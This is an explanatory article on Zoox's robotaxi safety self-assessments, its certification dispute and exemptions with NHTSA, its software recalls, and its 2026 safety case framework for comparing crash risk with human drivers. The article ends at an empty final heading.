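# Zoox's safety reports and safety case, and how Jesse Levinson presents them

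## US safety reporting and Zoox's reports from 2018 on

Zoox, based in Foster City, California, builds and operates robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry passengers. Jesse Levinson and Tim Kentley-Klay founded the company in 2014, and Amazon acquired it in 2020. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. It seats four riders face to face and can travel in either direction without turning round. Zoox (2025) gives its length as 3.63 metres and its top speed as 75 miles per hour. The company opened a ride-hailing service in Las Vegas in 2025. On July 29, 2026, it won the first US approval for limited commercial use of robotaxis without human controls, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

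Levinson is chief technology officer and leads the company with Aicha Evans, the chief executive. In Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026), he argues that Zoox can do things other companies can't because it is vertically integrated, meaning it designs the car, writes the driving software and runs the fleet. Waymo, its larger rival, buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai and adds its own technology. Vertical integration also gives Zoox more to prove, since it must show that the seats, brakes and airbags are safe as well as the driving.

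### Self-certification and the voluntary report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, writes the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS), rules on equipment and crash protection. Each maker certifies for itself that its vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve a new car before it goes on the road, but checks afterwards. In September 2022, for example, it ordered Zoox to explain the basis for its certification after public material suggested that the company's vehicle might not comply with some of the standards.

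None of these standards measures how well a car drives itself. That gap matters less for a conventional car, because a licensed human drives it. There is no equivalent federal test for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the driving. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough to operate without a human driver, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports. State rules on testing and disclosure fill the gap only partly and unevenly.

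What the federal government offers instead is guidance. In September 2017 NHTSA issued *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, which sets out twelve safety elements and invites developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment explaining how they deal with them. Toyota (2020) used the twelve as chapter headings in its own self-assessment, which makes it a convenient place to see them listed:

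- system safety
- operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive
- detection of objects and events, and the response to them
- fallback to a low-risk condition when something fails
- validation methods
- interaction between people and the vehicle
- cybersecurity
- crashworthiness
- behaviour after a crash
- data recording
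- consumer education and training
- federal, state and local law

No heading on that list requires a crash rate or a mileage figure. NHTSA lets developers address the elements through "industry best practices, their own best practices, or other appropriate methods", so there is very little a company could get wrong. The official template gives four purposes for the self-assessment: to show the public that developers are considering safety and that they are working with the Department of Transportation, to encourage the industry to set its own norms, and to build public trust. NHTSA estimates that writing one takes 600 hours.

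NHTSA keeps an index of these reports and says on its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page that being listed is not federal endorsement or approval. Sixteen reports, including Zoox's, were public by June 2019, according to a list in slides hosted by NIST, the federal standards institute. The index now links to 26. In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), a paperwork filing, NHTSA lowered its forecast of new submissions from 20 to 4.

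A few months after the guidance appeared, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo had published anything, and that Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment and analysis". In 2019, however, NHTSA applauded Zoox and eleven other organisations for publishing, saying that open communication builds public confidence.

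A self-assessment is much weaker than a safety case, but the two are easy to confuse because both describe hazards, tests and backup systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts with a claim that could be false, for instance that a robotaxi will injure people less often than human drivers do on the same streets. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones (the software avoids collisions at a given rate, a failed battery does not disable the steering, remote staff do not give dangerous advice) and provides evidence for each. A critic can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for example by showing that the simulations leave out cyclists at night.

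In a self-assessment, a company can cover validation methods, one of the twelve elements, by writing that it tests in simulation, then on a track, then on public roads. In a safety case, it would have to give the results of those tests and argue that they are good enough. Publishing a safety case does not make the argument sound, and a company may publish its method while keeping the evidence private. Zoox (2026) published a framework for its safety case only in August 2026. For the eight years before that, the documents in its safety series were self-assessments.

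### The 2018 report

Zoox sent its first report, *Safety Innovation at Zoox: Setting the Bar for Safety in Autonomous Mobility*, to NHTSA on or about December 17, 2018, when it still planned to open a robotaxi service in 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Startup Zoox Inc. Sends Safety Report to Regulator* (2018) says Mark Rosekind, Zoox's chief safety officer, who had run NHTSA under President Obama, co-wrote the report. Levinson and Evans later described the report as an account of the company's safety philosophy that dealt mostly with the test fleet.

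That fleet consists of Toyota Highlander hybrids fitted with Zoox's sensors and software, with a human driver supervising. Zoox (2025) tells police and first responders that these cars meet all the FMVSS. They are useful for testing software, but they provide little evidence about a car with different seats and steering and nobody aboard who could take the wheel.

Zoox calls its safety philosophy "Prevent and Protect". Prevention means analysing the risks a vehicle will meet and removing them before a crash, while protection covers airbags, seat belts and anything else that limits harm when prevention fails. In Velodyne Lidar's 2019 *An Interview with Mark Rosekind, Chief Safety Innovation Officer at Zoox*, Rosekind said the car industry, by contrast, had mostly waited for crashes and then tried to make them survivable. His model was aviation, since by his count US commercial flying had one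 death over a decade, compared with more than 350,000 on the roads.

The recap Zoox published three years later also sets out the order of testing. Software runs first in simulation and on a rig called LabBot, which joins the software to real hardware. It then moves to closed tracks and private roads, and finally to public roads with human operators on board. Zoox wrote that findings from each stage feed back into the others. The recap does not include a pass mark for moving from one stage to the next.

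### The 2021 report

The second volume came out in June 2021, six months after Zoox unveiled the purpose-built vehicle. In the opening letter, Levinson and Evans wrote of the vehicle, "It is not just a concept or prototype design; it actually works," and credited it with more than 100 safety innovations that conventional cars lack.

Zoox (2021) counts any new feature meant to prevent a crash or protect people inside and outside the car as a safety innovation, regardless of its measured effect. The report does not include the full list. It describes nine innovations, which it says comprise over 30 features, and sorts them into three groups.

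Driving control covers independent braking and active suspension at each wheel, four-wheel steering, and the ability to drive in either direction. Zoox claims shorter stopping distances without giving a distance or naming a car for comparison. It says the steering should keep the vehicle within a few centimetres of the path the software has calculated, even when it takes a curve at speed.

The car protects riders with five types of airbag, arranged for a cabin with no dashboard to hold them, and with seat belts that it checks before it will move. A seat sensor detects a rider, a buckle switch detects that the belt is fastened, and an infrared camera checks for a coded pattern on the webbing to detect when a rider has tucked the chest strap behind their back.

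The remaining group, "no single point of failure", is the most technical. Its principle is that no one broken part should leave the vehicle unable to reach safety. The vehicle has two high-voltage batteries beneath the passenger seats and two powertrains, each with its own motor. The batteries normally work in parallel as a single battery.

If the front battery malfunctions during a trip, it disconnects itself from the system and the rear battery powers everything, including the steering and brakes, with what Zoox calls "no loss in vehicle function". The robotaxi can finish the trip and then return to base for servicing. If the rear motor also fails, the vehicle can still move because either battery can power either motor, so the rear battery drives the front motor. If both high-voltage batteries fail, or both of the converters that step down their voltage, Zoox says two 12-volt packs can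 still get the vehicle to the side of the road, switch on the hazard lights and open the doors.

Steering and braking also have backups. The wheels at either end can steer the car on their own, either of the two brake controllers can work without the other, and an electronic parking brake on a separate system can stop the car in an emergency.

Two computers, the Executive Motion Unit and the Backup Motion Unit, detect the fault and manage the switch. Each can coordinate steering and speed through its own power supply, and each constantly checks the other for failures. A known weakness of using two units is that a disagreement between them indicates a fault but not which unit has it. Zoox's answer is that both are "high-integrity" hardware with an extremely low likelihood of undetected failure, but it gives no figure. Spare batteries and motors also protect only against parts that break independently,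 not against driving software that misjudges a cyclist while every part of the car is working.

Zoox uses this architecture to explain the difference between fail-safe and fail-operational systems. A fail-safe system does no damage when something goes wrong, like a robotaxi that detects a fault and stops. A fail-operational system also keeps working, like the robotaxi that completes its trip on one battery. The difference matters because stopping can cause harm, especially in a live traffic lane. Zoox wrote that its "aspiration is to be fail-operational as much as possible", with fail-safe responses throughout the vehicle.

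The report typically words its safety claims as aspirations. It calls eliminating single points of failure a "design objective", and it also presents crash protection as a goal, measured against the five-star scale that NHTSA uses to rate new cars in crash tests. Conventional cars protect the driver and front passenger best, because those seats are occupied most often. Zoox's vehicle has no fixed front, so any seat may face the impact, and Zoox evaluates all four against the five-star criteria. Rosekind's letter in the report says that the company intends to provide the equivalent of a five-star rating for every occupant. Levinson had made a stronger claim at the vehicle's unveiling in December 2020, when he listed "the equivalent of five-star crash safety protections for all four seats" among the things it already had, according to Assembly magazine.

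The 2021 report describes clearly, and often in detail, how engineers meant the car to behave, but it offers almost no evidence of how the car did behave. It contains no crash-test scores that would settle which wording was right, no component failure rates, and no results from deliberately disabling a battery or a motion unit. The vehicle was in crash testing by 2022, Rosekind told Ed Bernardon in the podcast *Zoox's Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*.

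### The 94% claim

The report's case for replacing human drivers rests on one statistic. In his letter, Rosekind writes that, according to NHTSA data, human choice or error causes 94% of crashes. Five pages later, the report repeats the figure as fact and promises that removing these mistakes "will save thousands of lives". The letter has footnotes for its totals of road deaths but none for the 94% figure.

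The number comes from a survey in which NHTSA's investigators examined more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded a "critical reason", usually the last thing to go wrong before the collision, and they assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. In its 2015 summary of the survey, NHTSA warns readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road with worn tyres, the critical reason is recorded as a driver error, although better lighting or tyres might have prevented the crash. Rosekind was running NHTSA in 2015, so he should have been familiar with this caveat.

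Even if human error did cause 94% of crashes, a robotaxi would not necessarily prevent that share of them, because an ADS introduces errors of its own. The relevant measure is how often it crashes per mile compared with people driving on similar roads, and the 2021 report does not include that comparison. The Star's *Zoox puts the accent on safety for its self-driving robotaxi* (2021), a news-agency story about the report, repeats the 94% figure with no source or qualification.

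### Reception and later volumes

Zoox submitted the 2021 volume to NHTSA as a voluntary self-assessment, and much of the press coverage was about the car. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* described the steering, batteries and airbags, and noted that the government had issued no firm safety regulations and had left it to the industry to prove its vehicles safe.

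Andrew J. Hawkins responded critically in The Verge article *How to build a driverless vehicle that doesn't make you barf*, calling reports of this kind a "glossy marketing tool". He wrote that they generally leave out fleet size, total miles driven and disengagement rates, which measure how often the software forces a human safety driver to take over. Waymo, he noted, had recently published crashes and near-misses from over 6 million miles.

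The criticism applies to Zoox's report, which doesn't give fleet size, mileage or a disengagement rate. The disengagement rate would have needed some interpretation, since a vehicle without controls has no driver to hand over to and the rate could only have come from the Highlanders. Fleet size and mileage don't have this problem.

Rosekind had said in 2019 that transparency about the software, the vehicle and the service was critical for public trust, and he did not defend the omissions on principle. He told Hawkins, "If we want trust, it's data, transparency, and experience." He said Zoox intended to be as open as Waymo and would release crash and collision data at some point in the near future. On that account, the 2021 report introduced the hardware, and the data would come later.

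Rosekind also doubted that anyone knew what the data would have to show. When Bernardon asked him how safe is safe enough, he replied that nobody had answered that question for ordinary road traffic in a hundred years, and that it was "kind of naive" to expect the right metrics for a new technology. This is a fair point about the field, and it helps explain why Zoox could publish two volumes on safety without stating how safe its vehicle had to be.

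In its 2021 report, Zoox promised further reports on the software and artificial intelligence that drive the vehicle, on operational safety, and on particular features such as the collision avoidance system and the detection of emergency vehicles. A footnote in its 2026 framework refers readers to a safety report with the matching title "Operational Safety" for more detail on how Zoox monitors the fleet. In the footnoted passage, Zoox describes a loop in which events on the road lead to software changes, new training for operators or revised procedures. If an event, or a run of similar ones, creates an unexpected risk above an acceptable level, Zoox may restrict, pause or ground the service while it works on a remedy.

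Zoox still faced criticism over how openly it shared its results when its robotaxis reached San Francisco. ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* described the company's approach to public disclosure as "go-slow" and named Waymo's published mileage and crash analysis as the benchmark it would have to meet.

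## Levinson's idea of a safety case and the federal record to July 2026

Zoox's first two reports dealt with testing and hardware, while Levinson explained in talks and interviews how the company would decide whether its robotaxi was safe enough. In 2017 he based his argument mainly on how badly people drive. By 2021 he said that a developer has to calculate how well its own system drives, and in 2025 he called this calculation the hardest technical part of the job.

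Levinson made his early case for the safety of self-driving cars at Stanford, where he had taken his doctorate and worked on the technology. In the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Safety and Self-Driving Cars* (2017), he starts with the 40,000 deaths and more than a million injuries a year on US roads. Cameras identify objects, and radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) locates them in three dimensions. He argues that a car with sensors covering every direction can therefore react much faster than a person when somebody makes a strange turn or jumps into the road. It also can't be distracted by texting or impaired by alcohol. Levinson thought robotaxis could avoid about 95% of accidents "just by being attentive and not doing stupid things", and that avoiding the last 5% would need more advanced AI that could read people's gestures and emotions.

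He gave no source for the 95%. Like the 94% in the 2021 report, it leaves out the computer's own mistakes. He was also speaking loosely, since removing 95% of accidents would be a twentyfold improvement, but a moment later he predicted "a decent order of magnitude", which is tenfold.

### Putting a number on safety

In a 2021 interview with GeekWire, Levinson said a company must be able to show that its vehicle is "unambiguously and quantifiably significantly safer than humans" before releasing it. He said it was "not appropriate" to do some experiments and then wait to see what happened on real roads.

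Levinson described the method that October in Scale AI's *The Challenges of Full-Stack AV Development With Jesse Levinson of Zoox* (2021). Zoox follows engineering standards such as ISO 26262, which covers failures in a car's electronics, and SOTIF, which covers cases where nothing breaks but the system misjudges the situation. Levinson considered this necessary but not enough, because a company could meet every standard and still build a vehicle that drives worse than a human. Zoox therefore also feeds its simulations and test results into software that estimates how many miles the vehicle would drive between collisions, between injuries and between deaths, a measure it later called CIF. It repeats the estimate for every software version, together with the hardware it runs on and the ODD, and keeps a driver on board until the estimates reach its thresholds. Levinson called the thresholds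 "pretty strict" but said Zoox had not made them public.

Levinson had good reason to want an estimate instead of waiting for results from the road. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths work out to roughly one per 75 million miles. *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Zoox had only just passed 1 million autonomous miles when Levinson spoke at a Fortune conference in December 2025. A million miles without a death is very weak evidence about fatal crashes, and each software update changes the driving system being tested.

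Simulation has to fill the gap. Zoox can play recorded drives through new software to check what it detects, but recordings are less useful for testing decisions. If the new software pulls away a second earlier than the old version did, the other cars in the recording carry on as if nothing had changed. Zoox therefore turns chosen moments of recordings into simulations, where simple planning software lets the other road users react. It also builds scenarios from scratch. Levinson spoke of running 10,000 to a million after each change, to check whether an improvement in one situation has made another worse.

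An estimate produced this way depends on how realistic the simulated road users are. If they give way more readily than real drivers do, the predicted distance between collisions will be too long. Levinson told Scale AI that the simulator does not need to be perfect, because cameras, radar and lidar tend to fail in different ways. A company using cameras alone would need either a near-perfect simulator or billions of test miles for every release.

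Combining cameras and lidar has a real statistical advantage, but it depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle about once in 100 million. If half of the cameras' misses happen in conditions that also defeat lidar, both will miss about one in 20,000. Levinson acknowledged that the sensors are "not completely independent" but gave no figure for how often they fail together.

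His preference for a hybrid design comes from the same concern. He didn't want hand-written rules for every situation, because engineers would never finish writing them. He also didn't want one neural network to do everything from sensing to steering, because engineers would struggle to find out why it made a mistake. At Zoox, neural networks combine the sensor data and interpret the scene, while a simpler and faster system uses lidar and radar to check that the car isn't about to hit something. In a June 2025 quotation that CEOInterviews published as *Jesse Levinson on AI architecture*, he said Zoox was "directly measuring the 3D structure of everything around us" and had written collision avoidance explicitly into the software.

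Levinson also argued for vertical integration on safety grounds. He told Scale AI that a company that treats a bought car as a black box misses a large part of the safety case, because it cannot examine how the car's hardware and firmware might fail.

### What "safer than a human" leaves open

Levinson gave his shortest definition of a safety case at the same June 2025 Society for Science symposium. He called it "basically a set of quantitative arguments" that the vehicle will drive more safely than a human in the same environment, according to CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*. He said the work is so hard because the company has to make the car that safe and then prove it. In *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles*, the Society's account of the event, Vargas says Levinson connected this quantification with public trust.

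The words "in the same environment" matter because a national crash rate would be a poor comparison. A robotaxi operating in central San Francisco encounters more pedestrians and fewer high-speed crashes than the average American driver.

A profile that CEOInterviews compiled from several appearances quotes Levinson making a stronger claim, that Zoox's internal bar was to be "many, many times better than humans" at avoiding collisions. The site does not identify the interview, so the wording is less certain than that of the transcribed talks. In the same profile, Levinson puts Tesla's system at about 100 times less safe than a human but gives no such figure for Zoox.

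In these statements, Levinson didn't specify how many times better the car must be, or better than whom. He told Scale AI that people are "pretty good drivers, especially when they're paying attention", so it matters whether the comparison is with an average driver or a sober and attentive one. It also matters which outcome he means, because a car could have fewer minor collisions than people do and still cause serious injuries more often. He also didn't say how much uncertainty Zoox would accept in its estimates. His account of what a company ought to prove is good, but up to 2025 he hadn't given outsiders the numbers they would need to judge whether Zoox had proved it.

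### The certification dispute

While Levinson's argument was about driving, Zoox and NHTSA spent three years in a dispute over equipment and whether rules written for human drivers applied to a car that a human cannot drive.

In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified the robotaxi as meeting all applicable FMVSS. It said a team with "hundreds of years of collective experience" had carried out physical tests, simulations and engineering analyses, and NHTSA quoted this passage in its special order of September 6. Zoox (2022) replied on November 7 that it had informed the agency of its plans that spring. NHTSA's *AQ23001 Close Resume* (2025) still calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for self-certifying such a vehicle when it could have asked for an exemption.

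NHTSA opened an audit query, a formal examination of the basis for the certification, on March 3, 2023. One issue, according to Fortune (2024), was whether Zoox had used its own test procedures to decide that some standards did not apply to its unusual vehicle. Inspectors later examined two of the robotaxis, and in December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances". The Washington Post reported that these involved eight standards and mentioned the missing brake pedal and rearview mirrors, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Zoox Robotaxis Do Not Meet Federal Safety Standards, Agency Says*. NHTSA did not publish the findings. The Post obtained them through a public records request to California regulators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

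Also in December 2024, Zoox was renewing its permit with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. On December 19, it asked the commission to excuse the robotaxi from inspections of parts it doesn't have, such as windshield wipers and mirrors. To support the request, it wrote that the vehicle "is certified to all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards", which Zoox (2025) quotes in a later letter. The commission renewed the permit two days later and granted the request.

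The sentence was literally true, since under US law the manufacturer certifies compliance. But a reader could easily take it to mean that compliance was settled, when NHTSA had been investigating that question for 21 months. NHTSA dates its inspection report only to December, so it is unclear whether Zoox had received the report when it wrote to California.

Zoox requested an exemption on June 5, 2025, but maintained its legal argument. NHTSA had already accepted that a car need not have a driver's seat or certain manual controls, and Zoox suggested that the agency could resolve any remaining ambiguity by interpreting its rules. NHTSA maintained that an exemption was necessary. On August 4, 2025, it granted one and closed the audit query, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all the FMVSS. Ten days later, Zoox sent California an updated request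 that dropped the claim of full certification.

NHTSA never made a final ruling that Zoox had broken the standards. It closed the query because the exemption covered the vehicles still on public roads; Zoox had already withdrawn some 2023 models. The episode is a reason for caution about Zoox's assurances of compliance, which the company had to take down, but it is little evidence of how well the robotaxi drives.

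### The two exemptions

The 2025 exemption was for demonstrations. Zoox could carry the public but could not keep any fares, and NHTSA (2025) initially capped the number of robotaxis operating at once at 50. To lift the cap, Zoox had to submit a full month's report and meet with the agency. NHTSA limited the vehicles to roads with posted speeds of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It also barred them from driving in heavy rain, heavy smoke or winds above 25 mph, and required a trained remote assistant to be on duty whenever they ran.

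Under the reporting conditions, Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury, and five to report other risky events, such as a robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Every month it had to list unplanned disengagements, hard braking, requests for remote help and the miles each vehicle drove.

Paid service required a different exemption. Levinson told the Fortune conference that he expected to charge for rides in Las Vegas in early 2026, subject to federal and state approval, but federal approval came in late July. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, covering windshield defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two aspects of occupant protection. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years.

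The legal test was whether the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and NHTSA concluded that it was. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters in a story carried by Claims Journal that the systems on the Zoox "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". NHTSA had compared the vehicle with the equipment standards, and there was still no federal standard for driving.

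NHTSA instead supervises the driving through "Operational Authorizations", permissions that it can widen or change as the technology develops. Baker Donelson, a law firm, says a company can start deploying under an initial authorization and request changes later. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep all its remote operators in the United States. It may not sell the vehicles to the public, and Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. State rules still apply, and in California Zoox needed further permits from two agencies before it could charge for rides, according to InsideEVs.

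### Five recalls

Zoox filed five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026, all for software. It owns every vehicle, so it can update the whole fleet without calling cars into a garage. In four of the five cases, it had finished updating the fleet before it filed the recall.

| Recall | Trigger | Vehicles | Injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, March 2025 | Braking too hard for a cyclist near a crosswalk, or for a rider approaching fast from behind | 258 | Three, in four collisions | Software updates in July and November 2024 |
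| Mispredicted cross traffic, May 2025 | Above 40 mph, wrongly expecting a car edging out of a driveway to enter the lane | 270 | None | Software update in April 2025 |
| Fallen e-scooter rider, May 2025 | Losing track of a person lying beside a stopped or very slow vehicle, then moving off | 270 | Minor, from the rider's initial collision | Software update in May 2025 |
| Lane crossing, December 2025 | Crossing lane lines needlessly near intersections, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic | 332 | No collisions | Software updates in November and December 2025 |
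| Heavy smoke, July 2026 | Failing to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes | 105 | None | Operating measures, then a software update in July 2026 |

The hard-braking recall followed two crashes four days apart in April 2024, in which motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox's Highlanders. Press reports such as Claims Journal's (2025) mention those two, but NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) concludes from Zoox's braking data that Zoox's vehicles contributed to four collisions, one of which Zoox had not been required to report.

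Zoox did not think it had a defect. In its chronology of the case, Zoox says it repeatedly explained its preliminary view that neither braking problem posed an unreasonable risk, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was low. It had seen no repeat after April 28, 2024, and no cases on its driverless robotaxis. It filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and for transparency. Zoox calls the filing voluntary, but it came after ten months of federal investigation.

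The next two recalls bear on Levinson's argument for measuring the world in 3D. On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a passenger car that had edged towards the robotaxi's lane and stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. Even when lidar measures a car's position, the software still has to predict what its driver will do.

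A month later in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox says that below 0.5 metres per second, about 1 mph, the software could stop detecting someone lying right next to the vehicle. This detection failure was potentially grave, since in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian who was already on the ground. After each of these crashes, Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles while it investigated.

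The lane-crossing problem took much longer to fix. Zoox noticed it on August 26, 2025, when a robotaxi swung wide on a right turn and stopped partly in the opposing lane. By December 5, Zoox had found 62 unnecessary crossings, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The causes included mistaking other vehicles for double-parked ones, sudden changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. A first update in November dealt with only some of these causes. Levinson had told Scale AI in 2021 that going around double-parked vehicles had turned out easier than Zoox feared.

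On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene with no cones around it, braked hard and stopped. A remote assistant guided it out. Zoox reported the event to NHTSA five days later, as its exemption required. Reuters wrote that Zoox's recall followed Morrison's letter telling developers to stop interfering with first responders. Holland & Knight (2026) dates that letter to July 8, but Zoox states in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its safety committee decided on the recall on July 7.

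Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind, but left the space for the cause blank. Evans, the chief executive, had argued in an earlier interview, Masters of Scale's *AI & the future of safety*, that people should ask questions of a company "sending machines out there to drive among humans". A good first question would be why the software failed to respond to the smoke.

### Why the totals don't give a crash rate

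The vehicle counts in the five recalls add up to 1,235, far more than Zoox had on the road. Each recall counts every vehicle that ran the affected software, so the same car can appear several times, and the first four recalls include the Highlanders. The total also doesn't show how often the faults occurred. The lane-crossing recall covered 332 vehicles and 62 known events, while the smoke recall covered 105 vehicles and one event. A company that looks hard for faults and files promptly may also have more recalls than a less careful one.

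Crash totals also need careful interpretation, because a standing order issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS to NHTSA, whoever caused them. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10246*, a copy of one such filing, describes an SUV that hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light, after which the SUV's driver left the scene. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14152* describes a Highlander in autonomous mode that stopped abruptly after a left turn and was hit from behind by a car. Both crashes count equally in Zoox's total, although the ADS may well have contributed to the second. The second also involved a test car with a human operator, so it should be counted separately from crashes of driverless robotaxis.

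To calculate a collision rate, an analyst would have to separate the two kinds of vehicle and divide each kind's collisions by its mileage. A comparison with human drivers would also need the same definition of a collision for both, since people often don't report minor bumps. NHTSA has had much of the necessary data for the robotaxis since the 2025 exemption, which required Zoox to give the agency prompt crash reports and monthly mileage for each vehicle, but not to publish either.

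## The Safety Case Framework of August 2026

In 2025 Levinson called a safety case a set of quantitative arguments that a robotaxi drives more safely than a human. Zoox published its method for making those arguments in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. It shared the document first with Axios, where Qi Hommes, Zoox's vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, explained it.

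Zoox divides the risk into three domains: how well the software drives, how reliably the vehicle works, and how safely staff run the service. It estimates the risk in each, adds the estimates and compares the total with the record of human drivers. Changes to software, hardware or operating procedures may be introduced on public roads only if the total meets the company's target.

### Finding the hazards

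The work starts with a list of what could go wrong, which Zoox draws up using several standard engineering methods.

In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an engineer takes a component such as a brake controller, lists the ways it can fail and traces what each failure would do to the vehicle. In Fault Tree Analysis (FTA), the engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as "the robotaxi cannot brake", and works back to the failures that could cause it. If either of two failures would be enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add. If both have to happen together, the probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. The engineer can use these rules to calculate how much a second brake controller would reduce the chance of losing the brakes.

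Both methods deal mainly with things that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also finds accidents that could happen when every part works as designed. The engineer draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then asks what would happen if each command came too late or at the wrong moment, stopped too soon, or never came. For example, a remote assistant might approve a route around an obstacle just after a pedestrian has stepped into it, even though nothing in the car or the control room has failed.

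Zoox says these analyses determine where the vehicle needs backups and fault monitors, and provide safety requirements and test scenarios. The company also uses lessons from its own operations. A hazard that nobody identifies will have no requirement or test, and may also be missing from the estimated risk.

### Testing the driving

Zoox relies heavily on simulation to estimate how often a robotaxi driven by its software would crash. Ordinary simulated driving would be mostly uneventful, so Zoox uses optimisation software to search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely. The search might vary a cyclist's speed and distance until the robotaxi hits the cyclist, and then test many small variations on that case.

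A search like this finds far more collisions than real streets would produce, so Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets each kind of situation. In an invented example, the robotaxi hits the cyclist in one of every 50 simulated runs, and the fleet meets that situation once every 100,000 miles. The scenario then contributes one collision per 5 million miles. The frequency of a rare situation is hard to estimate when the fleet has met it only once or never.

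When Zoox replays recorded drives, it uses machine learning to pick out rare and dangerous moments. These recordings can include situations engineers would not have invented. Some scenes that are difficult for the sensors rarely appear in recordings and are hard to simulate accurately, so Zoox stages them at closed test facilities, where it can repeat them safely.

On the road, a separate collision checker also uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the path the main system has planned, and can intervene if the path looks unsafe. Levinson had long favoured this kind of simpler parallel system. It helps less if the same smoke or glare defeats both systems, a limit that also applies to combining cameras and lidar.

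Before it approves driverless operation, Zoox runs the finished software on real streets in its retrofitted Highlanders, with human drivers watching.

### Testing the vehicle and the remote staff

Zoox follows the ISO 26262 standard for its vehicle platform. Under this standard, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily somebody could keep control. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Control is a particular problem for Zoox because nobody in its robotaxi can take over the driving.

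Engineers then calculate what share of hardware faults the onboard monitors would catch. They also deliberately create faults, first in software and on test rigs, then in vehicles on a closed course. Zoox has explained how it tests the backups described in its 2021 report, but it still hasn't published the results.

Zoox also writes that it tests the robotaxi to "meet or exceed the performance requirements" in the applicable FMVSS. After its long dispute with NHTSA, it adds a footnote acknowledging the exemption and explaining that it designs the robotaxi to serve the purpose of the rules it is exempt from. For example, it treats its sensor-cleaning system much as another maker would treat windshield wipers.

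Operations include TeleGuidance, the remote staff who advise a robotaxi that asks for help. They can approve a route or suggest another, but the robotaxi makes all the driving decisions. Zoox estimates how often the staff might make a mistake or their tools might malfunction, and includes both in the total risk. It uses the same scenarios to design the staff's screens and to train and assess the staff. Including these errors is sensible, though it is probably harder to predict how often a person will misread a video feed than how often a circuit will fail.

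### Adding the risks together

The total is CIF, the estimate of miles between collisions, injuries and deaths that Levinson described in 2021. Zoox counts injuries from the lowest level of a standard medical scale upward and includes harm to anyone involved, whether riding in the robotaxi, walking, cycling or travelling in another vehicle.

Miles per event cannot simply be added. Suppose that driving errors cause one collision per 400,000 miles, and that vehicle faults and operating errors each cause one per 4 million. Adding the distances would give 8.4 million miles between collisions, which would make the whole system safer than any of its parts. The distances first have to become rates, as in this invented example:

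| Source of risk | Miles per collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | 400,000 | 2.5 |
| Vehicle platform | 4 million | 0.25 |
| Operations | 4 million | 0.25 |
| Total | about 333,000 | 3 |

In this example, halving the risk from vehicle faults would extend the distance between collisions only to about 348,000 miles, while cutting driving errors by a tenth would extend it to about 364,000. The sum also assumes that each collision belongs to one row. A collision involving a brake fault during an emergency swerve belongs to two, and an analyst who studies each domain separately could count it twice or miss it.

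### The human benchmark and safety clearance

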